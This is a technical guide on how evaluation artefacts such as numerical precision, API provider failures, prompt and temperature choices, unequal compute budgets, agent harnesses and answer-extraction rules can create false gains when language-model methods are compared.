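A rounding difference can change which token is chosen when two tokens are almost equally probable. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, while "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64% in another, so the two runs produced different words. Since the model predicts each token from all the text before it, the rest of the response can then differ too.

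Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on scores by running models at temperature 0 in 12 configurations, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 configurations, in points. FP16 and BF16 are both 16-bit formats, but FP16 is more precise. FP32 uses 32 bits.

| Model and benchmark | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
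|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, AIME 2024 | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH500 | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, AIME 2024 | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MATH500 | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0 |

R1-Distill reasons at length before it answers, which gives small differences more chances to change a token. Benchmark size also matters. In BF16, more than 90% of R1-Distill's MATH500 examples diverged at some point, but its accuracy varied by only about 1 point, because many diverging responses still reached the same answer or offset one another across the 500 questions. Responses offset one another much less on a 30-question exam.

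The result of a single run at temperature 0 still depends partly on chance, and researchers often don't report this variation. Averaging over many sampled responses reduces it. In BF16, the standard deviation of R1-Distill's average AIME score across six configurations was 1.7 points when averaging over 16 attempts and 0.4 points when averaging over 64. Yuan and colleagues recommend either averaging this way or using FP32 for a single greedy run. Full FP32 roughly doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. Their alternative, LayerCast, stores the weights in 16 bits but calculates in 32. It uses 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of examples diverge.

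Precision becomes a confounder if one method runs in BF16 and the other in FP16. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, found that switching between these formats changes greedy outputs even on the same hardware. They recalculated the model's last layer in FP32 whenever the top two tokens were close. On one type of GPU, this raised the share of identical outputs by 22 to 36 percentage points and slowed generation by about 4%. It is not a general solution, because the benefit disappeared at batch sizes of eight or more.

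### What inference software offers in 2026

Thinking Machines Lab solved the problem by rewriting the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depends on the batch, a property called batch invariance. With this change, all 1,000 Feynman responses were identical, but the software ran more slowly. A test of 1,000 requests to a smaller model took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 with the first batch-invariant version and 42 with an improved one.

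SGLang and vLLM, two leading open-source programs for running language models, now offer this as an option. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang adopted the new calculations. According to SGLang's current documentation, *Deterministic Inference*, the mode is off by default and also works above temperature 0, where the same seed gives the same response each time. vLLM's mode is still in beta as of late 2026. Its *Batch Invariance* documentation lists support for many NVIDIA, AMD and Intel processors, while an earlier version listed only NVIDIA's H and B series.

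Batch-invariant mode is worth testing on the model in question. Yang, In and Zhang reported in *Batch-invariance* (December 2025) that none of the small models they tried was batch-invariant under vLLM's first implementation. The software has changed since then, but the mode is easy to check by sending the same prompt in batches of different sizes and comparing the outputs.

Even when it works, batch invariance doesn't guarantee the same output on a different GPU or software version. It also doesn't make a run more representative. If greedy decoding gives a wrong answer to a question the model usually gets right, a deterministic system will repeat that error every time. Batch invariance is useful for finding out why two runs differ, but a comparison between methods can be fair without it, provided both run under the same conditions and over enough questions and attempts.

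### Errors from API providers

Many researchers send prompts to a company's API, an interface for using a model over the internet, instead of running the model themselves. Several companies may offer the same open model. Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA Diamond through different providers, kept everything else constant, and averaged four runs. Scores differed between providers for every model.

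Some of the causes had nothing to do with the model's ability. Some providers rejected requests because too many had arrived, while others returned empty or incomplete responses or enforced a lower output limit than they advertised. In one case, gpt-oss's reasoning setting did not reach the provider correctly, so all three reasoning levels performed the same. A researcher using that provider might have concluded that extra reasoning doesn't help.

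Epoch AI retried failed requests up to three times and counted any that still failed as wrong answers. It normally makes sure that no errors remain in the benchmark results it publishes, so this test shows what can happen without that check. It also found that providers served a newer model, GLM-4.6, noticeably worse than the more established Qwen3. A comparison between a new model and an old one can therefore favour the old one just because its providers have had longer to fix their bugs.

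The interface can affect scores. The developer MiniMax reports that scores on tau-bench, a test of agents that deal with simulated users, differed by 23 points between its own interface and the standard one that most providers support.

Using the same provider for both methods removes many of these differences, but not all. For example, a hidden output limit still hurts a method with long responses more than one with short responses. Before comparing scores, a researcher should count failed requests and incomplete responses for each method, and repeat the requests that failed for technical reasons. It also helps to check that a known model gets roughly its published score through that provider.

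### Same settings or best settings?

Suppose two methods score as follows at two temperatures. The numbers are made up.

| | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Old method | 55 | 50 |
| New method | 51 | 56 |

The old method leads by 4 points at temperature 0, but the new one leads by 6 at temperature 0.8 and by 1 when each method uses its better temperature. All three comparisons are accurate, and researchers disagree about which is fair.

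The case for shared settings is that they are simple, need few resources and are hard to manipulate. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) tested embedding models on a leaderboard that lets developers choose their own prompts. Giving one model its best prompt while the others kept their defaults changed the rankings. When one model got its best prompt and the others got their worst, any model could reach first place, including one that normally came last. This is strong evidence against tuning only one model's prompt, but it isn't evidence against tuning every model's prompt equally.

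The argument for separate settings is that no shared setting is neutral. *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026) summarises earlier work in which harmless format changes moved models by up to eight places on a leaderboard, and the best template for one model was not the best for another, even within the same family. A shared prompt may therefore favour one model, just as a shared learning rate can favour one training method.

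Two studies tested what happens when each model gets a better prompt. In *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (2025), structured prompting raised the scores of six models by 6% on average and changed their ranking on five of seven benchmarks. *Optimization before Evaluation* (2026) found only a weak correlation, below 0.5, between rankings with default prompts and rankings with optimised ones. Optimisation sometimes lowered a score, so an optimised prompt isn't always the best one. The prompting policy can therefore change how models rank, but a changed ranking alone doesn't show which ranking is right.

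Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend tuning temperature and top-p separately for each model and then keeping those values fixed across tasks. Choosing the values on the test questions can inflate the model's score. If ten temperatures are equally good and each measured score has an independent standard error of 2 points, the highest of the ten will on average be about 3 points too high. A baseline run at only one temperature does not have this bias. Tuning on separate questions removes it from the final score.

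The choice should depend on what the researcher wants to claim:

- If the claim is that a new method can replace an old one in an existing system without further work, both should use that system's settings.
- If the claim is that a method is better when people use it well, each method should get its own settings. The researcher should choose them on separate questions, with the same number of trials for each method, and fix them before the test.

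The test questions, scoring rules and output limit should be the same for both methods, and the limit should be high enough that it rarely cuts off a response. Each model should get the chat template it was trained with. If the method being tested is a prompt, only its wording should change, while the template, solved examples and answer format stay the same.

When the budget allows, it is better to compare methods both with shared settings and with settings tuned separately for each method. If a method wins both comparisons, the choice between them doesn't affect the conclusion. If it wins only one, its advantage depends on the settings.

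## How should methods that use different amounts of computation be compared?

Two methods with the same decoding settings can use very different amounts of computation, because many methods call the model several times per question to write drafts, criticise them or search again. Extra calls can raise accuracy whatever their purpose, so a gain over a single call may come from the added computation and not from the technique. Extra calls can also fail to help, as when repeating the document judgments tripled the assessment calls without reliably improving the answers. To separate the effect of the technique from that of the computation, the experimenter has to decide what the computation budget counts, then compare the methods at the same budget.

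### Calls, tokens, money and time

Computation is usually measured in model calls, generated tokens, money or waiting time. Suppose one method samples several 500-token answers and takes the most common one, while another writes a single answer of up to 4,500 tokens. The model generates 100 tokens per second and can write several answers in parallel. The scores in this example are made up.

| Budget per question | Vote over short answers | One long answer |
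|---|---|---|
| 1 model call | 50 (one answer) | 60 (4,500 tokens) |
| 1,500 generated tokens | 53 (three answers) | 49 |
| 4,500 generated tokens | 55 (nine answers) | 60 |
| 15 seconds | 55 (nine answers at once) | 49 (1,500 tokens) |

The result depends on both the size of the budget and whether it limits tokens or time. The long answer does better than the short answers with a budget of 4,500 tokens but worse with 1,500. Nine short answers and one long answer both use 4,500 tokens, but the long one takes 45 seconds, so the short answers do better under a 15-second limit.

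Providers also charge for input, which complicates comparisons of cost. If the prompt includes 10,000 tokens of documents, one call sends 10,000 input tokens and nine calls send 90,000. Many providers discount repeated text, but the size of the discount varies.

### Giving the baseline the same budget

The standard control spends the new method's budget on the simple baseline. For questions with short answers, this usually means sampling several answers and taking a majority vote, also called self-consistency. If a question has two possible answers and each attempt is independently right with probability p, a vote over three attempts is right with probability

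p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If a model has probability p = 0.6 of answering a question correctly, a majority vote over three independent attempts is correct with probability 0.648, and five attempts raise this to 0.683. For p = 0.4, three attempts lower the probability to 0.352. Voting raises accuracy on questions the model usually gets right and lowers it on the others, so the net effect depends on the mix of questions.

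For programming tasks, the baseline can run its code on example tests and try again if the code fails. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) compared three such baselines on HumanEval with three published agents, LDB, LATS and Reflexion, which debug their code, explore alternatives or reflect on their mistakes. The first baseline retried up to five times at temperature 0. The second, called warming, raised the temperature from 0 to 0.5 over the retries. The third started with a cheap model and moved to a more expensive one after each failure.

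Warming was not significantly less accurate than the best agent. Reflexion and LDB cost over 50% more than warming, and LATS cost over 50 times more. The original gains were therefore weak evidence that debugging or reflection helps, although they might still help on tasks harder than HumanEval's.

A retry baseline can also have an unfair advantage. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that the failure signal must be available to the deployed system. If the experimenter retries only the answers that the reference solution marks as wrong, the baseline gets help that no user could give it. The HumanEval comparison avoids this because the example tests come with each problem.

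### One agent or several

Multi-agent systems run several copies of a model, often in different roles, and pass messages between them. In a debate, for example, two copies answer the question and criticise each other's answers, and a third decides on the final answer.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave one agent and several multi-agent designs the same total cap on thinking tokens, the text a model writes while reasoning. These are average accuracies over four models and two benchmarks whose questions need several facts:

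| Cap on thinking tokens | Single agent | Debate | Sequential workers | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 37.0 | 36.4 | 28.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 38.8 | 37.9 | 33.3 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 42.0 | 38.7 | 42.0 |

The ensemble has a judge choose among independent answers, so it is not a majority vote.

Debate led by 8 points at the lowest cap, 100 tokens, but Tran and Kiela discount this result because so few tokens leave no room for useful reasoning. The single agent led at 1,000 tokens, but its lead over debate was only 0.6 points at 10,000. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue, one of the benchmarks, debate was 3 to 5 points ahead at every cap from 500 upwards. The paper's title is therefore too strong, but the results support using a single agent by default, since it did about as well with a simpler design.

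The methods had equal caps but did not use them equally. On MuSiQue with a cap of 1,000, the single agent built on Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote about half as much visible reasoning as the sequential workers and still scored higher (33.1 against 28.7), so the mismatch here strengthens the case for the single agent.

Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical reason to expect this. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything the single agent can read, and M the messages that one agent writes from C for the next. Since M comes from C, it can't carry more information about Y than C does:

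I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

The inequality guarantees that an ideal reader of C does at least as well as an ideal reader of M. Real models miss things in long or messy text, so a good summary may still help them. The sequential workers beat the single agent when Tran and Kiela replaced 70% of the context's tokens with random ones, but not when they replaced 30%.

Results vary more on tasks with tools and many steps. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 260 combinations of model, benchmark and agent design with the same tools and task prompts. Averaged over all benchmarks and designs, using several agents instead of one lowered performance by a relative 0.3%. On financial analysis, a team with a coordinator raised the success rate from a single agent's 34.9% to 63.1%. On a Minecraft planning benchmark, independent agents lowered it from 56.8% to 17.0%.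 The finance questions split into parts that agents can research separately, while crafting an item in Minecraft takes a few steps in a fixed order, and dividing those steps only adds messages.

Kim and colleagues matched the maximum number of iterations. They report that the multi-agent designs still used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens, so the finance gain could partly reflect extra computation. The independent agents also pooled their outputs without a vote, so this design can't serve as the majority-vote control. Kim and colleagues do cite earlier work in which debate did not reliably beat self-consistency.

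*Do More Agents Help?* (Fu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) measured token use instead of equalising it. The study ran six multi-agent systems and a single agent on ten benchmarks, three times each, all with GPT-4.1 and the same tools and scoring.

| System | Accuracy (%) | Tokens relative to the single agent |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 76.7 | 1 |
| EvoAgent | 79.7 | 1.27 |
| ChatEval | 74.9 | 4.34 |
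| Debate | 74.7 | 1.39 |
| Jarvis | 69.3 | 0.36 |
| CAMEL | 68.6 | 0.33 |
| AutoGen | 67.9 | 0.49 |

ChatEval and debate used more tokens than the single agent and scored lower, so they were a poor choice for this mix of tasks even without adjusting for budget. More discussion can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one. In 371 maths problems from one ChatEval run, the first answer was correct and the final output wrong 36 times, and the reverse happened 6 times.

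EvoAgent's 3-point gain is harder to interpret, because the single agent did not get the 27% extra tokens that EvoAgent used. Most of the gain also came from one benchmark, BBH, which accounted for 65 of the about 101 additional questions that EvoAgent answered correctly per run.

How Jarvis compares with the single agent depends on the task. On GAIA, a test of web research and file handling, Jarvis scored 46.7% against the single agent's 37.6% while using 28% fewer tokens, so extra computation can't explain the gain. These scores come from one run on 165 tasks.

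### Cost-accuracy curves

Plotting each system's accuracy against its cost shows the results at many budgets at once. The systems that no other system beats on both counts form the Pareto frontier. *Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Financial Document Question Answering* (2026) lists several costs for the same systems, which makes the idea easy to see:

| System | Accuracy (%) | Dollars | Seconds | Model calls |
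|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval | 57.8 | 0.005 | 3.6 | 1.0 |
| CRAG | 66.2 | 0.013 | 8.9 | 3.0 |
| IterRAG | 67.8 | 0.018 | 12.1 | 4.5 |
| FinAgent-RAG with router | 75.5 | 0.014 | 9.1 | 3.4 |
| FinAgent-RAG, full | 76.8 | 0.024 | 15.4 | 5.8 |

IterRAG is off the frontier because the version of FinAgent-RAG with a router, which chooses a strategy for each question, is more accurate and uses less of every resource measured. The full version is on the frontier, but it costs about 70% more than the router version and is only 1.3 points more accurate.

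In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor and colleagues draw the frontier with straight lines between systems because anyone can mix two systems. If one system scores 60 for 1 cent and another scores 70 for 3 cents, sending each a random half of the questions gives an average of 65 for 2 cents, so a third system that scores 63 for 2 cents is not worth using.

They argue that researchers should control for cost even if they don't care about it, because otherwise anyone can top a leaderboard by retrying more often. Someone choosing a product needs to know the cost in dollars at current prices, while someone studying a technique needs a measure of cost that stays the same when a provider changes its prices.

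The later *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, by Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), therefore plots accuracy against both dollars and tokens for nine models on nine benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the token frontier for three of the eight benchmarks it ran on, but on the dollar frontier for only one. The most expensive run reached the dollar frontier on one of the nine benchmarks, and more reasoning effort brought no gain in 21 of 36 comparisons. The leaderboard leaves out response times because running hundreds of agents in parallel distorts them.

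### Is agentic retrieval worth its cost?

A conventional retrieval system follows fixed steps, while an agentic one lets the model decide whether to search, what to search for and when to stop. *Is Agentic RAG worth it?* (Ferrazzi, Cvjeticanin and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on separate parts of the job. In this table, higher scores are better, and the fixed pipeline includes a component designed for each task.

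| Task | Measure | Fixed pipeline | Agentic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether to search, finance questions | F1 | 95.7 | 98.8 |
| Deciding whether to search, fact-checking | F1 | 87.9 | 64.6 |
| Rewriting the query, four datasets | nDCG@10 | 52.8 | 55.6 |
| Improving the list of documents, two datasets | nDCG@10 | 49.5 | 43.9 |

The agentic system cost up to 3.6 times as much, and neither approach was consistently better. In the last row, the fixed pipeline had a re-ranking model, while the agent could only search again. It did so about 10% of the time, and roughly half of the documents it retrieved were the same as before. An agent with a re-ranker might have done better, so this row is stronger evidence about the effect of re-ranking than about the effect of using an agent.

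Removing stages is another way to find out what the extra calls achieve. In *MARO*, Khoeurn, Oh and colleagues (2026) built a five-agent system to answer questions about Korean policy reports. Its answers scored 0.23 higher for completeness than plain retrieval's, on a scale from 0 to 2. Two simplified versions without the planning, selection and verification stages gained about as much, and the full system made at least 3.4 times as many model calls. The completeness gain therefore can't be credited to those three stages.

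### The harness as a confounder

On software tasks, the amount of computation an agent uses depends largely on the harness, which supplies the agent's instructions and tools and determines how much of the earlier conversation is resent at each step. If a new model or method runs in one harness and its baseline in another, the harness is a confounder.

Epoch AI reports that changing the harness on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, shifted GPT-5's score by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. More recent measurements suggest that large effects are confined to particular models. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, ran three models in three harnesses on the same 642 tasks:

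| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6 | 96.6 | 96.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5 | 96.0 | 97.7 |
| Inkling | 89.9 | 84.1 | 91.6 |

Kimi K3 scored higher than GLM-5.3 in two harnesses and slightly lower in Pi. Only Inkling's score changed much between harnesses. The harness affected token use more than scores. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent.

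Most published harness comparisons use single runs, but an agent's score can vary between identical runs. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) therefore compared the effect of changing the harness with the effect of repeating a run. They ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. On the 45 hardest SWE-bench Verified tasks, changing the harness altered the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same share as repeating a run. Changing the model altered the outcome of 26%.

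Averaged over the seven models, no harness was reliably better, but some models did clearly better in one harness than in another, and the better harness depended on the model. On a larger set of 445 tasks, Qwen3.8-27B scored 70.1% in OpenCode, 78.2% in Claude Code and 79.3% in mini-SWE-agent. One likely reason is that OpenCode does not continue a response that reaches the output limit. This ended 34 attempts, 33 of which failed. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did better in OpenCode, where it solved 27 of the 45 hard tasks in both runs, compared with 21 and 20 in mini-SWE-agent.

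Liu and Han also describe a study in which the same harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. A weak result may therefore reflect the connection instead of the harness.

Epoch AI recommends a standard harness for comparing models or methods, and the commercial products for finding out how much the best systems can do. Liu and Han's results are also a reason to rerun at least one configuration unchanged, and not to assume that a difference between harnesses found with one model will hold for another.

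### When using more computation is the contribution

Comparing methods at equal budgets can also hide a method's ability to use extra computation, which is an advantage when the baseline cannot. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) found that web-search agents did not improve when given only a larger allowance of tool calls, but benefited from it when they were also told how much of their budget remained. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) likewise reports that a bigger budget helped mainly when the agent had enough information or a capable enough model, and could lower the score otherwise.

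Similarly, in Tran and Kiela's results, the single agent gained 0.8 points and the ensemble gained 8.7 when the cap on thinking tokens rose from 1,000 to 10,000. The ensemble only caught up with the single agent, but a comparison at 1,000 tokens alone would not have shown how much more it gained from a larger budget.

*AgenticRAG* (2026) makes the case for using more computation in search. On one benchmark, its agent used 2.6 times as many tokens as a single search and raised recall@1, the share of the relevant documents found in the top result, from 8.4% to 49.6%. A user could easily find that gain worth the extra tokens. To credit the gain to the agent's decisions, an experimenter would also have to give the simple system the same number of tokens, perhaps by running several queries and merging the results.

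A method can also make better use of a fixed budget. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, gave a coding agent a context window of 20,480 tokens and 480 seconds per attempt. One configuration kept the full conversation, while the other shortened old tool results as the window filled and stepped in when the agent repeated itself or stalled. With the same model and limits, the first solved 43 of 169 tasks and the second solved 72. Three other models also improved with the second configuration, without retuning.

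## How can answer extraction and normalisation create a false gain?

A scoring program that misreads one method's responses more often than another's will give the two methods different scores, even if they use the same model, prompt and computation budget and answer equally well.

### Exact match, F1 and containment

The usual scorer for short factual answers comes from SQuAD, a 2016 reading-comprehension benchmark. As *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) describes it, the scorer lowercases the response and the reference, removes punctuation and articles ("a", "an", "the"), and collapses repeated spaces. If a question has several accepted answers, such as a name and its aliases, the scorer compares the response with each one and keeps the highest score.

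The comparison itself can follow one of three rules:

- Exact match (EM) gives 1 if the two texts are identical and 0 otherwise.
- Token F1 compares words. Precision P is the share of the response's words that also occur in the reference, and recall R is the share of the reference's words that occur in the response. The score is F1 = 2PR / (P + R).
- Containment gives 1 if the response includes the whole reference as an unbroken string, and 0 otherwise.

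Suppose the reference is "Barack Obama":

| Response | After normalisation | EM | F1 | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barack Obama | barack obama | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The answer is Barack Obama. | answer is barack obama | 0 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Obama | obama | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Barack H. Obama | barack h obama | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
| It was not Barack Obama. | it was not barack obama | 0 | 0.57 | 1 |

In the second row, two of the response's four words match, so P = 0.5 and R = 1, which gives F1 = 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5 = 0.67.

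If a training method's only effect is that the model writes "Barack Obama" instead of the full sentence, EM rises from 0 to 1 and F1 from 0.67 to 1, although the model has learned no new facts. Containment stays at 1, but it is too lenient. It accepts the wrong answer in the last row, and a model can raise its score by listing several candidates. A plain string search would even find the reference "Iran" in the response "Tirana".

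### How much brevity is worth

*Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini with three different answering prompts on *LoCoMo*, a benchmark of questions about long conversations. Average F1 was 18.7 with one published prompt, 36.1 with another and 52.9 with a prompt that asked for terse answers. The paper attributes the whole 34-point range to the length of the answers. A team that used the terse prompt for its new memory system and one of the others for the baseline could report a very large gain even if its memory were no better.

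The paper also gives an example in which "The country is Sweden" scores 0.40 against the reference "Sweden" when "the" counts as a word. The SQuAD rule removes articles, which raises the score to 0.50. Two papers can therefore both report "token F1" but use slightly different measures.

A small gain can come entirely from the text surrounding the answer. *Auditing Long-Term Memory Evaluation* (2026) compared two versions of the memory text and instructions given to a model on 1,540 LoCoMo questions. It ran the same scoring code on the full saved responses and on only the last line beginning "Answer:". The fuller version led by 2.02 points of F1 on full responses (95% interval 1.47 to 2.50), but trailed by 0.04 points on the answer lines alone (−1.18 to 1.19). The first interval excludes zero, but it only covers variation between conversations, not the error from scoring the wrong piece of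 text.

Normalisation also depends on the language. *On the Tip of the Tongue* used the official scorer for MKQA, a multilingual benchmark. This scorer also removes Spanish and Arabic articles and splits Chinese and Japanese text into single characters, so F1 scores in Japanese and Spanish are not comparable.

### Mathematical answers

Mathematics adds another step, because the same quantity can take many forms. The program has to find the answer, convert it into a mathematical object and test whether it equals the reference. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) lists failures at each step in the scorer behind a popular public ranking of open models:

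| Step | Example | What the old scorer did |
|---|---|---|
| Find the answer | A boxed 5 in the middle of a sentence | Found no answer |
| Convert it | The union of two intervals | Found no answer |
| Convert it | 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0 | Read it as 0 |
| Compare it | 1/3 and 0.333333 | Marked them as different |
| Compare it | k = 1 and 1 | Marked them as different |

The old scorer expected every response to end with "Final answer is [answer]. I hope it is correct." The prompt's solved examples showed this format, but some models ignored it. In *Re-evaluate Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct*, leaderboard user ChuckMcSneed asked why that model scored so far below its base model in mathematics. The maintainers replied that correct answers in any other format did not count. Anyone who trusted the two scores would have concluded that instruction tuning had damaged the model's mathematics.

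Hugging Face then wrote a better scorer and re-evaluated all 3,751 models on the 1,324 problems. Scores rose by 4.66 points on average, but very unevenly. Qwen models' scores more than doubled, and DeepSeek models' scores almost tripled because those models usually put answers in a box. In the overall ranking, which includes other benchmarks, the top four stayed the same, but many models moved up 200 places or more.

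If a model loses points for ignoring the requested format, its score measures both mathematics and format compliance, and a gain in one looks the same as a gain in the other. The penalty is still reasonable if other software has to read the model's answers.

Number formats cause a similar problem. Greek uses a full stop to separate thousands and a comma for decimals, the reverse of English. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, found that their scorer read the Greek "114.200" as 114.2 and marked a correct answer wrong. It also turned "3,5" into 35, which could make a wrong answer count as correct. The bug affected only 5 of 1,100 answers from one model, too few to change any conclusion. But it penalises only models that write numbers the Greek way, so it would count against the training the study was testing.

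### Multiple choice without reading the response

In multiple-choice tests, a program can avoid extraction by checking which option the model gives the highest probability. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for evaluating base models, describes two ways to do this. In the letter format, the prompt lists the options as A, B, C and D, and the program compares the probabilities of the letters. In the cloze format, the prompt contains only the question, and the program compares the probabilities of the options' full text.

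The cloze format needs a normalisation rule because longer texts usually have lower probabilities. Let P(a|q) be the probability of option a after question q, and P(a|u) its probability after the bare word "Answer:". The table shows how the four common rules score two options for the composition of the Earth's core; under each rule, the option with the higher score is selected. In this made-up example, ln P(a|q) is −3 for "iron" (one token) and −8 for "partly molten volcanic rock" (four tokens), while ln P(a|u) is −9 and −12, respectively.

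| Rule | Formula | Iron | Partly molten volcanic rock |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | ln P(a\|q) | **−3** | −8 |
| Token | ln P(a\|q) / number of tokens | −3 | **−2** |
| Character | ln P(a\|q) / number of characters | −0.60 | **−0.29** |
| PMI | ln P(a\|q) − ln P(a\|u) | **6** | 4 |

The character counts include a leading space. PMI stands for pointwise mutual information, and measures how much the question raises the option's probability.

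The same model output is right under two rules and wrong under the other two. OLMES therefore fixes one rule for each benchmark. It uses PMI for ARC-Challenge, CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA, whose options often have unusual wording, and the character rule for five others, including MMLU and HellaSwag. BoolQ and WinoGrande need no normalisation. Across the 15 models tested, the chosen rule scored at most 1.1 points lower on average than the best rule for each model.

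Switching between the letter and cloze formats has a larger effect. On ARC-Challenge, Hugging Face's leaderboard listed Llama2-13B at 59.4 and Llama3-8B at 60.2, while Meta's model card listed them at 67.6 and 78.6. Both sources used 25 solved examples, but the leaderboard used the cloze format and Meta used letters. Taking the older model's score from the leaderboard and the newer one's from Meta would give a gain of 19 points instead of 11.

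Neither format suits every model. The eight weakest models in the study scored close to chance with letters on ARC-Challenge but above chance in the cloze format. Llama3-70B scored 93.7 with letters and 69.0 in the cloze format. OLMES runs both and keeps the higher score, which is sensible for ranking base models of very different sizes. For a training method, it is better to report both, because a method that only familiarises the model with lettered options would raise the letter score and leave the cloze score unchanged. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found a similar pattern in their experiments, where newer models led only in the lettered format.

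### Finding the chosen letter

When a model reasons before answering, the scoring program must find the answer letter in its response. In *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) compared several extraction methods against human judgment. They ran eight models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on MMLU-Redux, a corrected set of 5,700 MMLU questions, and four annotators identified the intended answer in 1,000 responses. The table shows each method's agreement with the annotators as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, multiplied by 100.

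| Way of finding the answer | Question only | Reasoning, then a set format | Set format only | Solved examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 text patterns | 90.7 | 84.3 | 97.9 | 97.3 |
| Letter probabilities | 74.7 | – | 94.1 | 90.4 |
| xFinder (8 billion parameters) | 95.8 | 89.7 | 98.4 | 97.3 |
| Annotators with each other | 98.2 | 97.0 | 98.7 | 100.0 |

xFinder is a language model trained to extract answers. Every automatic method did worse on responses with reasoning, where people still agreed almost perfectly.

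This can change the conclusion of an experiment on prompting. Suppose the question is whether asking for reasoning improves accuracy. These are the changes in MMLU-Redux accuracy, in points, when the prompt asks for reasoning as well as the set format:

| Model | Scored with text patterns | Scored with xFinder |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all eight | −0.1 | +2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +3.1 | +3.7 |
| Mistral-7B | −4.4 | −0.1 |
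| Llama-2-7B | −5.4 | +0.4 |

When text patterns are used to extract answers, reasoning appears to be useless on average and harmful for two of these models. The patterns found no answer in 8.2% of the responses with reasoning, compared with 0.6% of those without. Not all of these misses are extraction errors. The annotators also found no valid answer in 29 of 250 responses with reasoning, often because the model contradicted itself or ran out of tokens, compared with 5 of 250 with the set format alone.

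xFinder makes errors of another kind. Molfese and colleagues built 1,000 responses whose reasoning supported one option and whose last line named another, which annotators would mark as invalid. The 8-billion-parameter xFinder recognised only 1.9% of them as invalid. It also tends to answer the question itself. When a text listed all the options and stated that one was correct without naming it, xFinder still chose a letter 58.9% of the time on MMLU-Redux, and 68.2% of its choices were right, far above the 25% expected from guessing. An extractor like this can lend its own knowledge to a method that gives vague answers.

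The worst case of faulty extraction comes from Kirouane and Petrocheilos, who fine-tuned several models to reason in Greek. Their prompt asked for a final line with the chosen letter, but their scorer searched the whole response and took the last option it found. A model lost the point if it gave the right letter and then explained why the other options were wrong, while a terse correct response kept it. On one test, this gave the fine-tuned model a false lead of 29.8 points, which disappeared when the scorer looked for the requested line first.

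Kirouane and Petrocheilos also withdrew an apparent loss from fine-tuning. All 12 fine-tuned versions had scored lower than the base model on commonsense questions, by 3.0 points. When they asked 300 of these questions again and requested only a letter, the fine-tuned versions scored 1.7 points higher than the base model. That lead is about five questions, so it is no evidence that fine-tuning helps, but the change suggests that the original loss came from how the models expressed their answers. Asking for only a letter isn't a general solution, because it lowered the base model's score on logic questions to 29.6%, below the 33% expected from guessing.

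### Why an accurate scorer can still mislead

All of these cases follow one rule. Let p be the share of a method's answers that are really correct and m the share that the scorer marks correct. The scorer's signed error is e = m − p, which is positive when the scorer is too generous and negative when it is too strict. For a new and an old method:

m(new) − m(old) = [p(new) − p(old)] + [e(new) − e(old)]

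The measured difference between two methods is the true difference plus the difference between their signed scoring errors. A scorer that lowers both methods' scores by 5 points therefore doesn't change the measured difference, but one that lowers only the old method's score by 5 points adds 5 points to the new method's measured gain.

The signed error combines two kinds of mistake. If the scorer accepts a share α of the wrong answers and rejects a share β of the correct ones, then

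m = (1 − β)p + α(1 − p), so e = α(1 − p) − βp

Suppose both methods answer 50% of questions correctly. The scorer rejects a tenth of the old method's correct answers, which gives it a score of 45%, and accepts a tenth of the new method's wrong answers, which gives it 55%. The result is a false 10-point gain, even though the scorer marks 95% of each method's answers correctly.

If the error rates α and β are the same for both methods, the measured difference is (1 − α − β) times the true one. With α and β both at 5%, a true gain of 10 points shows up as 9. Errors at the same rates for both methods therefore shrink a real gain but can't create a false one. For a comparison, it matters more that the two methods have the same error rates than that those rates are low.

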